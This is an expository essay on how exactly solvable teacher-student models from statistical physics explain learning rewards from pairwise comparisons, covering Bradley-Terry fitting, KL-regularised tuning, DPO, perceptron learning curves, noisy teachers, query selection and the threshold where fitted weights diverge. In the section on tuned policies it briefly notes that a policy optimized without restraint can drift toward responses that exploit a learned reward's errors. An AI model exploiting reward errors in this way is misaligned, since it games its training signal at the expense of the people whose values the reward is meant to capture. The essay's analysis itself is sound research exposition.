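# What exactly solvable teacher-student models reveal about learning values from comparisons

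## What it means to learn values from comparisons and to solve a model of it

Preference learning means inferring what someone values from the choices they make between alternatives. Developers of large language models use it to tune a model after its initial training on text. People, or other models, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm turns many such picks into a numerical score for responses. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate, older line of work, rooted in statistical physics, studies learning by calculation. The analyst writes down a rule, shows a simple learner only examples of it, and computes the learner's error exactly. The question is how much such calculations predict about how well real preference-tuned systems generalize, whether they improve gradually or in sudden jumps, and how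 they fail.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of answers from several language models, someone asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses this comparison as its running example. The person may have liked the correct name, the caution, the length or the full sentences, but the comparison records only which answer they preferred, which is one bit. A learner has to work out from thousands of such bits which properties count, and how much.

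### From comparisons to a reward

The standard starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a number attached, its true reward r(x, y), and that response A beats response B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. So the judge makes mistakes, mostly when the two responses are close in reward. Because the formula depends only on gaps, adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, and no amount of comparison data could reveal the shift. The formula also assumes that all responses lie on one scale of value, which human judgements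 may or may not satisfy.

Fitting a reward model means running the formula backwards. Given n comparisons, the learner looks for the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable, which amounts to maximizing the sum of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. The result is the learned reward. In practice engineers take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. If φ(x, y) stands for the list of d numbers (features) by which the network represents a prompt and response, the new layer computes a weighted sum, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). The gap between two responses is then

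w·[φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)],

and the fitting problem becomes logistic regression on feature differences, a textbook method. The number of features is large. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, all older models.

Physics-style calculations apply to preference tuning only because of this reduction. With the features frozen, reward modelling is a high-dimensional linear problem of a kind theorists have solved many times. But engineers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so φ changes along with w, and a theory of the last layer alone does not account for this change.

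### From a reward to a tuned policy

A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is called a policy. With a learned reward in hand, the obvious next step would be to change the policy until its responses score as high as possible. Liu and colleagues give the reason nobody does exactly this: the learned reward is imperfect, and a policy under unrestrained optimization can drift towards responses that exploit its errors. The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference tuning. The policy π then maximizes

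(average reward) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It averages, over the tuned policy's responses, the log-ratio of each response's probability under the tuned policy to its probability under the reference policy. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy.

This problem has an exact solution, often called an exponential tilt:

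π_tilt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π_tilt) for each prompt. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so π = π_tilt maximizes the objective.

Suppose the reference policy gives the Zuma answer 60% and the Ramaphosa answer 40%, and the learned reward is 1 higher for the Ramaphosa answer. The tuned policy then gives the Ramaphosa answer 64% at τ = 1 and 97% at τ = 0.25. The same learned reward can thus shift the policy slightly or make one answer nearly certain, depending on τ. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) presents the common core of RLHF-style methods as combining pairwise preferences into a single scalar reward, then tilting the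 reference distribution by it.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Early large systems avoided computing it by using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy in small steps.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets round it by algebra. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

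r(x, y) = τ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it drops out. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this cancellation as an important advantage of the method, given how hard Z(x) is to compute. What remains is a formula for the probability of each comparison in terms of the policy alone:

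P(A beats B) = σ( τ log[π(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − τ log[π(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)] ).

DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible under this formula. It has no separate reward model, but the log-ratios implicitly define a reward.

In theory, the two routes are more similar than their engineering suggests. Both fit a logistic likelihood to the same comparisons, and if the reward model and the policy could represent any function, both would end at the same tilted policy. Their results differ when data are scarce or the models are too limited. Liu and colleagues read the recent theory as favouring an explicit reward model where sample efficiency or robustness to a wrong model matters most, and DPO where the policy network can capture the structure of the preferences well.

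### Teachers, students and the overlap

With human comparisons, nobody knows the true reward, so nobody can measure how far the learned reward is from it. The teacher-student set-up removes this obstacle because the analyst knows the true values. In the version defined by Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) in *Statistical physics of inference*, the teacher draws ground-truth values at random and generates data from them by a known probabilistic rule. The student receives the data, along with full or partial information about how the teacher made them, and tries to recover the ground truth. If the student fully knows the form of the rule, applying Bayes' theorem gives the lowest error any method can achieve. If the student assumes the wrong rule, the analyst can calculate how much this increases the error.

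The set-up comes from the perceptron, an early artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. To apply it to preferences, let the teacher be a list of d weights, t, and let x be the features of response A minus those of response B. A noiseless teacher chooses A when t·x is positive. This teacher is a perceptron whose threshold must be zero, because swapping A and B reverses the sign of x and should reverse the choice. A Bradley-Terry teacher chooses A with probability σ(t·x). The student is given the difference vectors and the teacher's choices, and produces its own weights w.

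How good is w? The basic measure is the overlap R, the cosine of the angle between w and t. It is 1 when the student has found the teacher's direction and 0 when the student has learned nothing. What one would like to know in practice is the generalization error: the share of new comparisons on which the student's ordering differs from the teacher's noiseless ordering. When the feature differences follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with no preferred direction, the overlap settles it completely:

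generalization error = arccos(R) / π.

Only the part of x that lies in the plane of w and t affects either verdict, and within that plane x points in a uniformly random direction. Student and teacher disagree when x falls in the wedge between their two dividing lines, and the two halves of that wedge together take up a fraction angle/π of the circle. At an overlap of 0.5, the student therefore gets one comparison in three wrong. The error is about 14% at an overlap of 0.9 and still 4.5% at 0.99.

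A Bradley-Terry teacher's judgements sometimes contradict its noiseless ordering, so a student with zero generalization error would still fail to match some fresh judgements. The accuracy that engineers measure on held-out human comparisons includes this noise, so it can't be compared directly with generalization error. R also ignores the length of w, so a student can rank perfectly and still produce a reward that changes the policy far too much. Doubling w changes no ordering, but it doubles every reward gap and so has the same effect on the tuned policy as halving τ.

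### Why a few numbers suffice

The solvable models use the proportional limit, in which the number of comparisons n and the number of features d both go to infinity while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. With 4,096 features and 40,960 comparisons, α is 10. In this limit the error generally settles at a definite value for each α, and plotting the error against α gives a learning curve. Classical statistics instead holds d fixed and lets n grow, which drives the error of a correctly specified model to zero. That limit poorly describes a reward layer with thousands of weights and perhaps tens of thousands of comparisons.

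Although the student has d weights and d goes to infinity, the calculation reduces to a few equations in a few unknowns. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) explains why for a broad family of models, and the reasons are easy to follow in the case of comparisons.

The loss on each comparison depends on the weights only through two sums, w·x and t·x. When x has many random components, these sums are jointly Gaussian with zero mean, so their variances and covariance fully determine their distribution. The variances and covariance depend only on the length of w, the length of t and the overlap between them, so no other property of the d weights affects the loss.

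In high dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the teacher, and the share with overlap R shrinks roughly like (1 − R²)^(d/2). Chance alone would therefore leave the student at R = 0. But directions with a higher overlap explain the comparisons better, and because there are αd comparisons, this effect is also exponential in d. As d grows, one value of R comes to dominate and the contributions of the others become negligible, so an intractable integral over weights reduces to a search for that value. This is also why n/d is the right ratio to fix. With far fewer comparisons than features, the data would have almost no effect on R, and with far more, the data would dominate.

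The winning value barely depends on which comparisons the student saw, a property physicists call self-averaging. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (Clark and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes the classic case, Elizabeth Gardner's 1980s calculation of the volume of weight vectors that correctly classify a set of random points. For large problems, the logarithm of that volume, per dimension, is the same for practically every draw of the points. Similarly, the pressure of a gas barely depends on what its individual molecules are doing.

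Gardner's problem also gives a compact example of what a solved model delivers. Take P random points in N dimensions with labels that are pure coin flips, and ask up to what ratio α = P/N a linear rule can still classify all of them with a safety margin κ. The answer is

1/α = average of [max(0, κ − z)]² over a standard Gaussian z.

With no margin, the right-hand side is one half, so α = 2. A linear reward model with 4,096 features can therefore agree with nearly 8,200 verdicts that carry no information. With fewer training comparisons than that, perfect agreement is no evidence that the model has learned anyone's values. The result does not depend on the exact distribution of the individual features because, as Clark and Sompolinsky note, the central limit theorem removes its effect. This is a first hint of universality, the finding that many non-Gaussian datasets give the same curves as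 Gaussian ones with matching means and covariances.

### How theorists do the calculation, and what counts as proof

"Exact" here means exact in the limit, for the assumed data, teacher and student. Whether a formula is a theorem depends on the method used to derive it.

The replica method is the oldest and most flexible. It assigns every weight vector w a probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), so that a large β concentrates the probability on the best fit, and it needs the average over datasets of log Z, where Z is now the normalizing constant of this distribution over weights. Averages of logarithms are hard and averages of powers are easier, so the method uses the identity

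average of log Z = limit, as s → 0, of (average of Z^s − 1)/s.

For a whole number s, Z^s describes s copies (replicas) of the student learning from the same dataset. Averaging over the dataset leaves an expression that depends on the copies' overlaps with each other and with the teacher. The theorist then assumes that all pairs of copies have the same overlap, solves for whole s, and takes s to zero as though the formula also held for non-whole values. This is not a proof, and Cui calls such steps "formally ambiguous, yet physically intuitive". Cui reports that the equal-overlap assumption is always right for convex problems, meaning those whose loss has a single valley, and agrees well with simulations in most others. Convex problems include logistic regression on frozen features but not training a whole network on comparisons.

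The cavity method is closely related but avoids the strange limit. It adds one new weight or data point to a large problem, works out how everything already there responds, and requires the new element to be statistically like the rest. Clark and Sompolinsky use it to rederive Gardner's result and two others in a few pages. The method is easier to check, though in this form it is still a physics derivation rather than a rigorous proof.

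Approximate message passing is an algorithm that refines an estimate of the weights over repeated passes through the data, correcting at each pass for the influence of its own earlier estimates. Because of this correction, a recursion in a few numbers, called state evolution, can predict the algorithm's error after every pass. Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari proved this in 2011 for a basic version of the algorithm on Gaussian data, and others have since extended the result. Cui shows that the algorithm's fixed points obey the same equations that the replica method produces. They are also points where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Message passing can therefore be used to prove replica formulas, at least where one can show that the algorithm reaches the minimum.

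The convex Gaussian min-max theorem provides a fully rigorous method, based on an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s. It replaces the fitting problem, which contains a large random matrix of feature differences, with a much simpler problem that contains only two random vectors. When the fitting problem is convex and the data are Gaussian, the two problems have the same optimal value in the limit, and solving the simpler one yields the student's overlap and error. The theorem does not cover non-convex training, where most of the open questions about reward networks lie.

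### Three views of what the calculations are worth

Researchers disagree about how far these models apply to working systems. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take the most optimistic position in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a "learning mechanics" is taking shape, built on solvable settings and simplifying limits, and that it should prioritize accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. They compare solvable learning models to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to solve and similar enough to other atoms to help explain them. One success is that engineers can tune learning rates on narrow networks and reuse them on wide ones. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning of language models seems to happen near a regime in which the network acts as a linear model on fixed features. If that holds for preference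 tuning too, the frozen-feature calculation is more realistic than it looks. They acknowledge that linearized models miss feature learning and often overstate how much data a network needs, that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of the behaviour, and that working up to language models will be "a heavy lift".

One argument for typical-case calculation is that its main rival, worst-case theory, can miss sudden changes in the error. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, point out that the error need not be smooth just because an upper bound on it is. Cui recounts that worst-case theory historically described steady improvement with more data, while exact calculations found abrupt jumps to perfect generalization, known as phase transitions, in some models.

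That rival tradition holds that a guarantee should not depend on knowing how the data arise. It goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and to Leslie Valiant's framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A typical result gives an upper limit on the error for n examples, at a stated level of confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao brought this style of analysis to RLHF in 2023. Such results for reward learning often keep the Bradley-Terry formula for the verdicts but drop the assumption about which prompts and responses turn up. This matters for preference tuning because the tuned policy goes on to produce responses unlike the ones people compared, and a statement about typical data may fail on those responses. The physicists acknowledge that their approach assumes more. Zdeborová and Krzakala place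 it nearer to information theory, where the properties of the noise are known, than to traditional statistics, where the aim is to assume as little as possible. Martin and Mahoney grant that the statistical-mechanics approach often needs rather strong assumptions about distributions. However, a bound that holds for every distribution may be far above the error that anyone observes, because it has to cover the worst one.

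A more sceptical view is that striking results from small models tell practitioners little. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make this argument in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* about phenomena such as double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets more parameters, and grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Theorists have written a great deal about both, but double descent fades under ordinary regularization and generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets. The paper criticizes narrow explanations of these phenomena, not solvable models of preference learning, but the argument extends naturally to them because a sharp transition in a Gaussian teacher-student model could also turn out to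 be a curiosity that seldom appears in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar still consider an unusual setting useful when it tests or corrects a broad theory of how networks learn, but see little use in an explanation that applies only to that setting.

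## How many comparisons a learner needs in exactly solved models

Exact models work best when a student learns a linear reward, because they then give the error for every number of comparisons, including constant factors. Physicists worked out most of this result around 1990 while studying the perceptron.

When the teacher's reward is linear, t·φ, a comparison depends only on the feature difference x = φ(A) − φ(B). Anything the two responses have in common cancels, including every feature that describes the prompt alone. If the features of single responses are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the differences are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance 2Σ, so comparisons provide the centred inputs that perceptron theory assumes. Let y be +1 when the teacher picks A and −1 when the teacher picks B. Swapping A and B reverses the signs of both x and y, so a student can learn only from the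 product yx, which is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Finding a weight vector w for which w·(yx) is positive for every comparison is the classical perceptron problem. With a Bradley-Terry teacher, the problem becomes logistic regression without an intercept.

The link is decades old. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall with making ability a linear combination of features in 1973, and Böckenholt with recasting the Bradley-Terry model as a special logistic regression in 1988. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes how today's reward models are trained in the same terms. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021), by Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, also covers Thurstone's model of choice, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative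 normal curve and allows the same reduction.

When the features of x are Gaussian and scaled to unit variance, the generalization error depends only on the overlap R and equals arccos(R)/π, because student and teacher give different answers only in the wedge between their dividing lines. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) prove the same formula by Gaussian integration in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*. The remaining step is to find R for a given student and number of comparisons.

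### A student that only adds

The simplest student scales the features of the differences to unit variance, multiplies each difference by the teacher's verdict and adds up the results to get w = Σ yx. Physicists call this Hebb's rule. One can calculate its overlap by hand using the law of large numbers, without the replica method.

Take t to have length 1 and split each term yx into a part along t and a part perpendicular to it. The part along t is y(t·x). Call its average m. After n comparisons these parts add up to about nm. The perpendicular part of x has no influence on the verdict, so those parts point in random directions and add up like the steps of a random walk. Each has length close to √d, so their sum has length close to √(nd). The overlap is therefore

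R = nm / √(n²m² + nd) = m√α / √(1 + m²α).

For a noiseless teacher, y(t·x) is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, whose average is m = √(2/π), or about 0.80. The generalization error is 29% at α = 1, 12% at α = 10 and 4% at α = 100. For large α the error approaches 1/√(2πα), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. *Neural Networks* gives the same rate for Hebb's rule.

### The price of a noisy teacher

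The teacher's noise enters this formula only through m. When the true reward gap is g, a Bradley-Terry teacher picks the better-scoring response with a probability that makes the average verdict 2σ(g) − 1. Averaging over Gaussian gaps and integrating by parts gives

m = average of g(2σ(g) − 1) = 2 × average of σ′(g),

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. At unit signal strength, meaning that reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the average slope is 0.207 and m is 0.41. Since R depends on α only through m²α, the student needs (0.80/0.41)² ≈ 3.7 times as many comparisons to do as well as it would with a noiseless teacher. Its errors at α = 1, 10 and 100 rise to 38%, 21% and 7.6%.

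Kadıoğlu and colleagues derive the same factor for a general choice curve. They write it with a 4 in place of the 2, because the difference between two responses has twice the variance of one. They also point out that the student doesn't need to know the factor, because it changes the length of w but not its direction, and the direction determines every ordering.

A factor of 3.7 is fairly small for a teacher this unreliable. At unit signal strength, the teacher contradicts its own noiseless ordering in about a third of comparisons. If it had flipped the same share of answers at random, regardless of the gap, the student would have needed about eight times as many comparisons as with a noiseless teacher. Bradley-Terry errors increase the number less because they fall mostly on near-ties, which contribute little to the sum along t. The factor depends heavily on signal strength, falling from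 about 11 when the typical gap is half as large to 1.3 when it is three times as large.

### Students that use the comparisons better

Adding each comparison to w is an inefficient way to learn from a noiseless teacher, because a comparison whose outcome the student could already have predicted moves w as much as one that corrects an error. A better student tracks the version space, the set of weight vectors that agree with every comparison so far.

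The classical calculations cover three ways of using the version space. A Gibbs student picks a member at random. A max-margin student picks the member whose dividing line is farthest from its closest training example. A Bayes-optimal student judges each new comparison by a majority vote of all members, and no method can do better on average. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) collects the constants for all three. The table compares these students with Hebb's rule and ridge regression, which fits the verdicts +1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The last column follows from the formulas.

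| Student, with a noiseless teacher | Error for large α | Comparisons per feature for 1% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hebb's rule | 0.40/√α | 1,590 |
| Ridge regression | 0.24/√α | 580 |
| Gibbs | 0.625/α | 63 |
| Max-margin | 0.50/α | 50 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.44/α | 44 |

With 4,096 features, the gap between the first row and the last is the gap between 6.5 million comparisons and 180,000.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) explains the change from 1/√α to 1/α in terms of information. As learning proceeds, the logarithm of the version space's volume, per weight, behaves like log ε, where ε is the error. A new random comparison shrinks the version space only if students in the version space disagree about the outcome, and the chance of that is proportional to ε. So log ε falls at a rate proportional to ε, which gives ε proportional to 1/α. The student learns less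 from each new comparison because it can already predict more of the outcomes.

The Gibbs constant is √2 times the Bayes constant. Given the comparisons, the teacher is distributed like a random member of the version space, so its overlap with a Gibbs student equals the overlap R between any two random members. Averaging many members of unit length gives a vector of length √R, whose overlap with the teacher is R/√R = √R. When R is close to 1, taking the square root halves the distance from 1. The error varies as the square root of that distance, so it falls by a factor of √2, from 0.625/α to 0.442/α.

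Nobody can average exactly over a version space in thousands of dimensions, so it matters how close ordinary algorithms come to the Bayes-optimal error. Aubin and colleagues proved the error formula for any convex loss with a penalty on the squared length of w, confirming the replica result, and then solved it for the common losses. Logistic regression with the best penalty comes within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error. Their simulations with a standard software library at d = 1,000 matched the curves closely, and they omitted the error bars because they were too small to see. Martin and Mahoney had named this kind of agreement along the whole learning curve as a main attraction of the statistical-mechanics approach. Bounds that hold for all weight vectors at once guarantee only a rate of 1/√α on the same problem.

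So in this model, the logistic loss that engineers already use to train reward models is nearly optimal under two conditions. The engineer has to weaken the penalty as the number of comparisons grows, because a fixed penalty does not achieve the 1/α rate. A linear rule also has to be able to reproduce the teacher's labels. When Aubin and colleagues tried a teacher whose classes no single line can separate, logistic regression did very badly.

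### Why noise matters more to a good student

All the 1/α laws assume a noiseless teacher. If the teacher instead follows the Bradley-Terry model, no single comparison can rule out a weight vector, so the version space is no longer a useful concept. For large α, classical statistics gives 1/(Jα) as the smallest achievable squared angle between w and t, where J is the information that one comparison carries about a direction perpendicular to t. At unit signal strength, J is the average of σ′(g), the same 0.207 as before. The best possible error is then about 0.70/√α, compared with 0.77/√α for Hebb's rule.

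To reach a 1% error, the best student needs 36 times fewer comparisons than the crudest when the teacher is noiseless, but only 17% fewer with this noisy teacher. Noise multiplies the number of comparisons the crudest student needs by 3.7 and the number the best student needs by about 110, from 44 per feature to 4,900. People's judgments are noisy, so the perceptron constants to use for preference data are probably those from the 1/√α laws rather than the 1/α laws.

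How well the noiseless laws hold depends on the noise level. In *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, Hsu and Mazumdar (2023) found that the number of examples needed for logistic regression on Gaussian features has two change-points, which separate regimes of low, moderate and high noise. The information formula shows where these regimes come from. When the typical reward gap, b, is small, every verdict is nearly random and the number of comparisons needed scales as 1/b². When b is large, the teacher's verdicts are noisy only for near-ties, which carry almost all the remaining information, and the number scales as 1/b. When b is so large that the range of gaps with noisy verdicts is narrower than the student's own uncertainty, the student cannot detect the noise and learns at the noiseless rate. A student can therefore start on the fast 1/α curve and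 move to the slow one as it improves.

### Choosing what to ask

When random comparisons become uninformative because the student can predict them, it helps to ask about the ones it cannot predict. Seung and colleagues do this by training an even number of students on the same comparisons, each a random member of the version space. They look through new pairs until they find one where half the students prefer A and half prefer B, ask the teacher about that pair, and retrain the students.

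"Query by Committee" uses a guessing game to show why the choice of questions matters. One player thinks of a number between 0 and 1, and the other guesses numbers and is told "higher" or "lower". If the guesses are random, the error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If each guess splits the remaining interval in half, the error halves every time. A large committee does the same to the version space of a perceptron, cutting it roughly in half with each query. Each answer then gives close to one bit of information, however much the student already knows. The error therefore falls exponentially, and with a very large committee, each further batch of d comparisons halves it late in learning.

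A committee of two does hardly better than choosing questions at random until α is well above 1. Finding a question on which the two students disagree also takes longer as the error falls. The waiting time grows as the inverse of the error, so at a 1% error they disagree on about one random pair in a hundred. The replica calculation behind the result relies on a simplifying assumption about how students at different stages overlap, though simulations agreed with it.

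A developer who collects preferences usually has to choose from a fixed pool of response pairs that is larger than the budget for human judgements. Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019), in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, studied how much the best possible choice from such a pool can gain. They used the replica method to count how many subsets of a given size lead to each volume of the version space. Almost all subsets give the same volume, which makes the result of random choice predictable. No selection strategy can get below the smallest volume that any subset attains. In the cases they studied, simple strategies based on message passing come close to this limit by querying the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain under the current estimate. The calculation may need corrections near the limit, where the equal-overlap assumption becomes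 doubtful, but Cui and colleagues expect these to be small.

The best choice may also change as the student learns. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, consider pairs that arrive one at a time. The student computes its predicted reward gap for each pair and decides whether to request the teacher's verdict. If the verdict contradicts its prediction, the student corrects w in proportion to the size of the predicted gap. Because each example is used only once, the length of w and its overlap with t follow smooth, deterministic curves when d is large. Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, had shown in simulations how the random fluctuations of the overlap die out as the number of weights grows. Ordinary control theory can therefore be applied to two differential equations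 instead of thousands of weights. Mignacco and Mori (2025) developed this approach for training schedules in general in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*.

The best policy depends on the goal. If only the final error counts and the student has a fixed budget of questions, it should ask about pairs with an intermediate predicted gap, skipping near-ties and clear cases. The student rarely gets clear cases wrong, and although it often gets near-ties wrong, under this learning rule those mistakes produce corrections too small to justify using a question. The range of gaps it asks about should narrow as learning proceeds, and the gain over other policies is greatest when the budget is small. A greedy policy, which always asks whatever reduces the error fastest at that moment, starts with too wide a range and runs out of questions before the end.

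If every wrong prediction during learning counts against the student, near-ties become the best pairs to ask about, because the student is most likely to guess wrong on them. The greedy policy then asks only when the predicted gap is below a threshold that shrinks in inverse proportion to time. The error also falls in inverse proportion to time, while the number of questions grows only logarithmically, so the error again falls exponentially in the number of questions. A simplified version of this rule performed well against four published ones on synthetic data. Its pattern of asking a lot early and predicting more later also appeared on chest X-rays, which are not Gaussian.

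Much of this depends on the student being linear. For a small two-layer network, Cui, Mignacco and Mori found that the greedy policy must take the hidden units into account, and that a rule based on the output alone can select almost entirely different examples. A reward network trained end to end is closer to the two-layer case. Cui, Mignacco and Mori also optimized the schedules numerically, so better ones may exist.

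I think the assumption of a noiseless teacher is the main reason for anyone planning data collection to be cautious about these results, because the exponential gains disappear when the teacher follows the noisy Bradley-Terry model.

A comparison carries the most information about direction, 0.25, when the two items are exactly tied. Random pairs at unit signal strength average 0.207. In high dimensions all difference vectors have nearly the same length, so no choice of pairs can exceed the 0.25 maximum. Perfect selection therefore saves at most another 17% of the comparisons, and the error still falls only as 1/√α. When typical gaps are three times as large, the possible saving rises to a little over half. The error can fall exponentially only while the student's uncertainty is wide compared with the range of gaps over which the teacher's answers are noisy.

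### When pairs share responses

Every curve so far rests on the assumption that the difference vectors are independent. Preference data often break this assumption, because a person may rank several responses to one prompt, which produces all the pairs at once. If A beats B and B beats C, a noiseless teacher must prefer A to C, so the third comparison adds no information. The differences A − B and A − C also have a correlation of one half, whatever the teacher prefers, because they share A.

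For Hebb's rule, one can calculate how much less the comparisons from a ranking are worth than independent ones. In the sum Σ yx, the features of each response are multiplied by its wins minus its losses. In a noiseless ranking of K responses, this multiplier runs from −(K − 1) to K − 1 in steps of two, and its mean square is (K² − 1)/3. Repeating the random-walk argument with these multipliers shows that the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons are worth only 3/(K + 1) times as many independent ones. Ranking four responses gives six comparisons worth 3.6 independent ones, and ranking nine gives 36 worth about 11. However many pairs one forms from N responses, they are never worth more than 1.5N independent comparisons.

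Kadıoğlu and colleagues noted that two earlier analyses hold only if every response appears in a single pair, and they studied the general problem. They proved that, for a fixed accuracy and up to logarithmic factors, it is enough to have a number of responses N proportional to d and a number of comparisons proportional to dN. They suspect that fewer comparisons would be enough, and their experiments support this. With 2,500 synthetic responses and up to 50,000 random comparisons, the error of a Hebb-like student stopped improving noticeably after about N log N comparisons (roughly 19,600), whether 0%, 20% or 40% of the verdicts were flipped. The random-walk argument predicts much the same for a noiseless teacher, because 19,600 comparisons among 2,500 responses are equivalent to about 3,150 independent ones, and 50,000 are equivalent to only about 3,490.

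That ceiling comes from the student's rule, though, and a better student can exceed it. If the student's rule uses the fact that rewards follow a bell curve, a complete noiseless ranking of many responses nearly determines each reward, up to a shift and a scale. Once there are more responses than features, the student can solve for t almost as if it had observed the rewards. Reuse can therefore make learning much slower or much faster than the curves for independent comparisons predict, depending on the algorithm. Reuse can't replace variety, however, since fewer than d distinct responses leave some directions of t unexplored.

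In practice, learners sometimes seem to need far fewer comparisons than any of these counts. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a medical study that trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among just 80 images. The network reached an AUC of 0.92 on a test set (AUC measures ranking quality, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect). No student could find an arbitrary direction in 5.9 million dimensions from 80 images. The images, the network or both must have had structure that left far fewer directions to learn, and a model with d equally important Gaussian features leaves out that structure.

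## Sharp thresholds in exactly solved models

In the learning curves described so far, each additional comparison lowers the error a little. Solved models also have thresholds, where a small change in the number of comparisons has a large effect. Martin and Mahoney define a phase as a range of settings in which a learner's overall behaviour changes smoothly, and a phase transition as a break between two such ranges. In models of learning from comparisons, theorists have found breaks in the size of the fitted reward weights, in the generalization error and in the accuracy of rankings. These breaks have different causes, so we can infer little about one from a result about another.

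### When the fitted weights become infinite

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the weight vector w that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. It breaks down if some w gives the chosen response the higher reward in every comparison. Each doubling of that w doubles every reward gap and so makes every verdict more probable. No finite w then maximizes the likelihood, and statisticians say that the estimate does not exist. If every direction gets at least one comparison wrong, very long vectors fit badly, so a finite best w exists.

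When verdicts are coin flips, Gardner's calculation puts the limit for a perfect fit at α = 2. Thomas Cover had reached the same number in 1965 by counting the ways a plane through the origin can split n points in d dimensions. His count implies that the chance of a perfect fit equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half when n = 2d. With 4,096 features, the chance of a perfect fit falls sharply, from 98% at 8,010 comparisons to 50% at 8,192 and 2% at 8,380.

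Verdicts that carry information move the threshold. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved where it lies for Gaussian features and a logistic teacher, which includes the Bradley-Terry case:

1/α* = minimum over t of the average of [max(0, tV − Z)]².

Z is a standard Gaussian. V is the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, divided by the standard deviation of reward gaps (the signal strength).

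The proof starts by rotating the feature axes so that the first lies along the teacher's weights, and multiplying each comparison's features by its verdict. All the information is then in the first column of the data, and the other d − 1 columns are noise. The linear combinations of the noise columns form a random subspace of n-dimensional space. The student can fit every comparison if some vector in that subspace, plus a multiple of the first column, has no negative entries. In high dimensions, a random subspace almost certainly meets a cone of vectors if the subspace's dimension plus the cone's effective dimension exceeds n, and almost certainly misses it otherwise. The vectors without negative entries form a cone of effective dimension n/2. The formula measures how much adding multiples of the informative column widens this cone.

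For coin flips, V is an ordinary Gaussian, so tV − Z has variance 1 + t² and the average is (1 + t²)/2. The minimum, at t = 0, is one half, which gives α* = 2 again. Solving the formula numerically for stronger signals gives these thresholds:

| Signal strength | Threshold α* | Comparisons for 4,096 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (coin flips) | 2.00 | 8,192 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 9,300 |
| 2.24 | 3.07 | 12,600 |
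| 3 | 3.67 | 15,000 |

A more consistent teacher therefore makes infinite weights more likely. With a noiseless teacher, the threshold is infinite because the teacher's weights fit every comparison. In Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 data points, the switch occurred at the threshold given by the formula.

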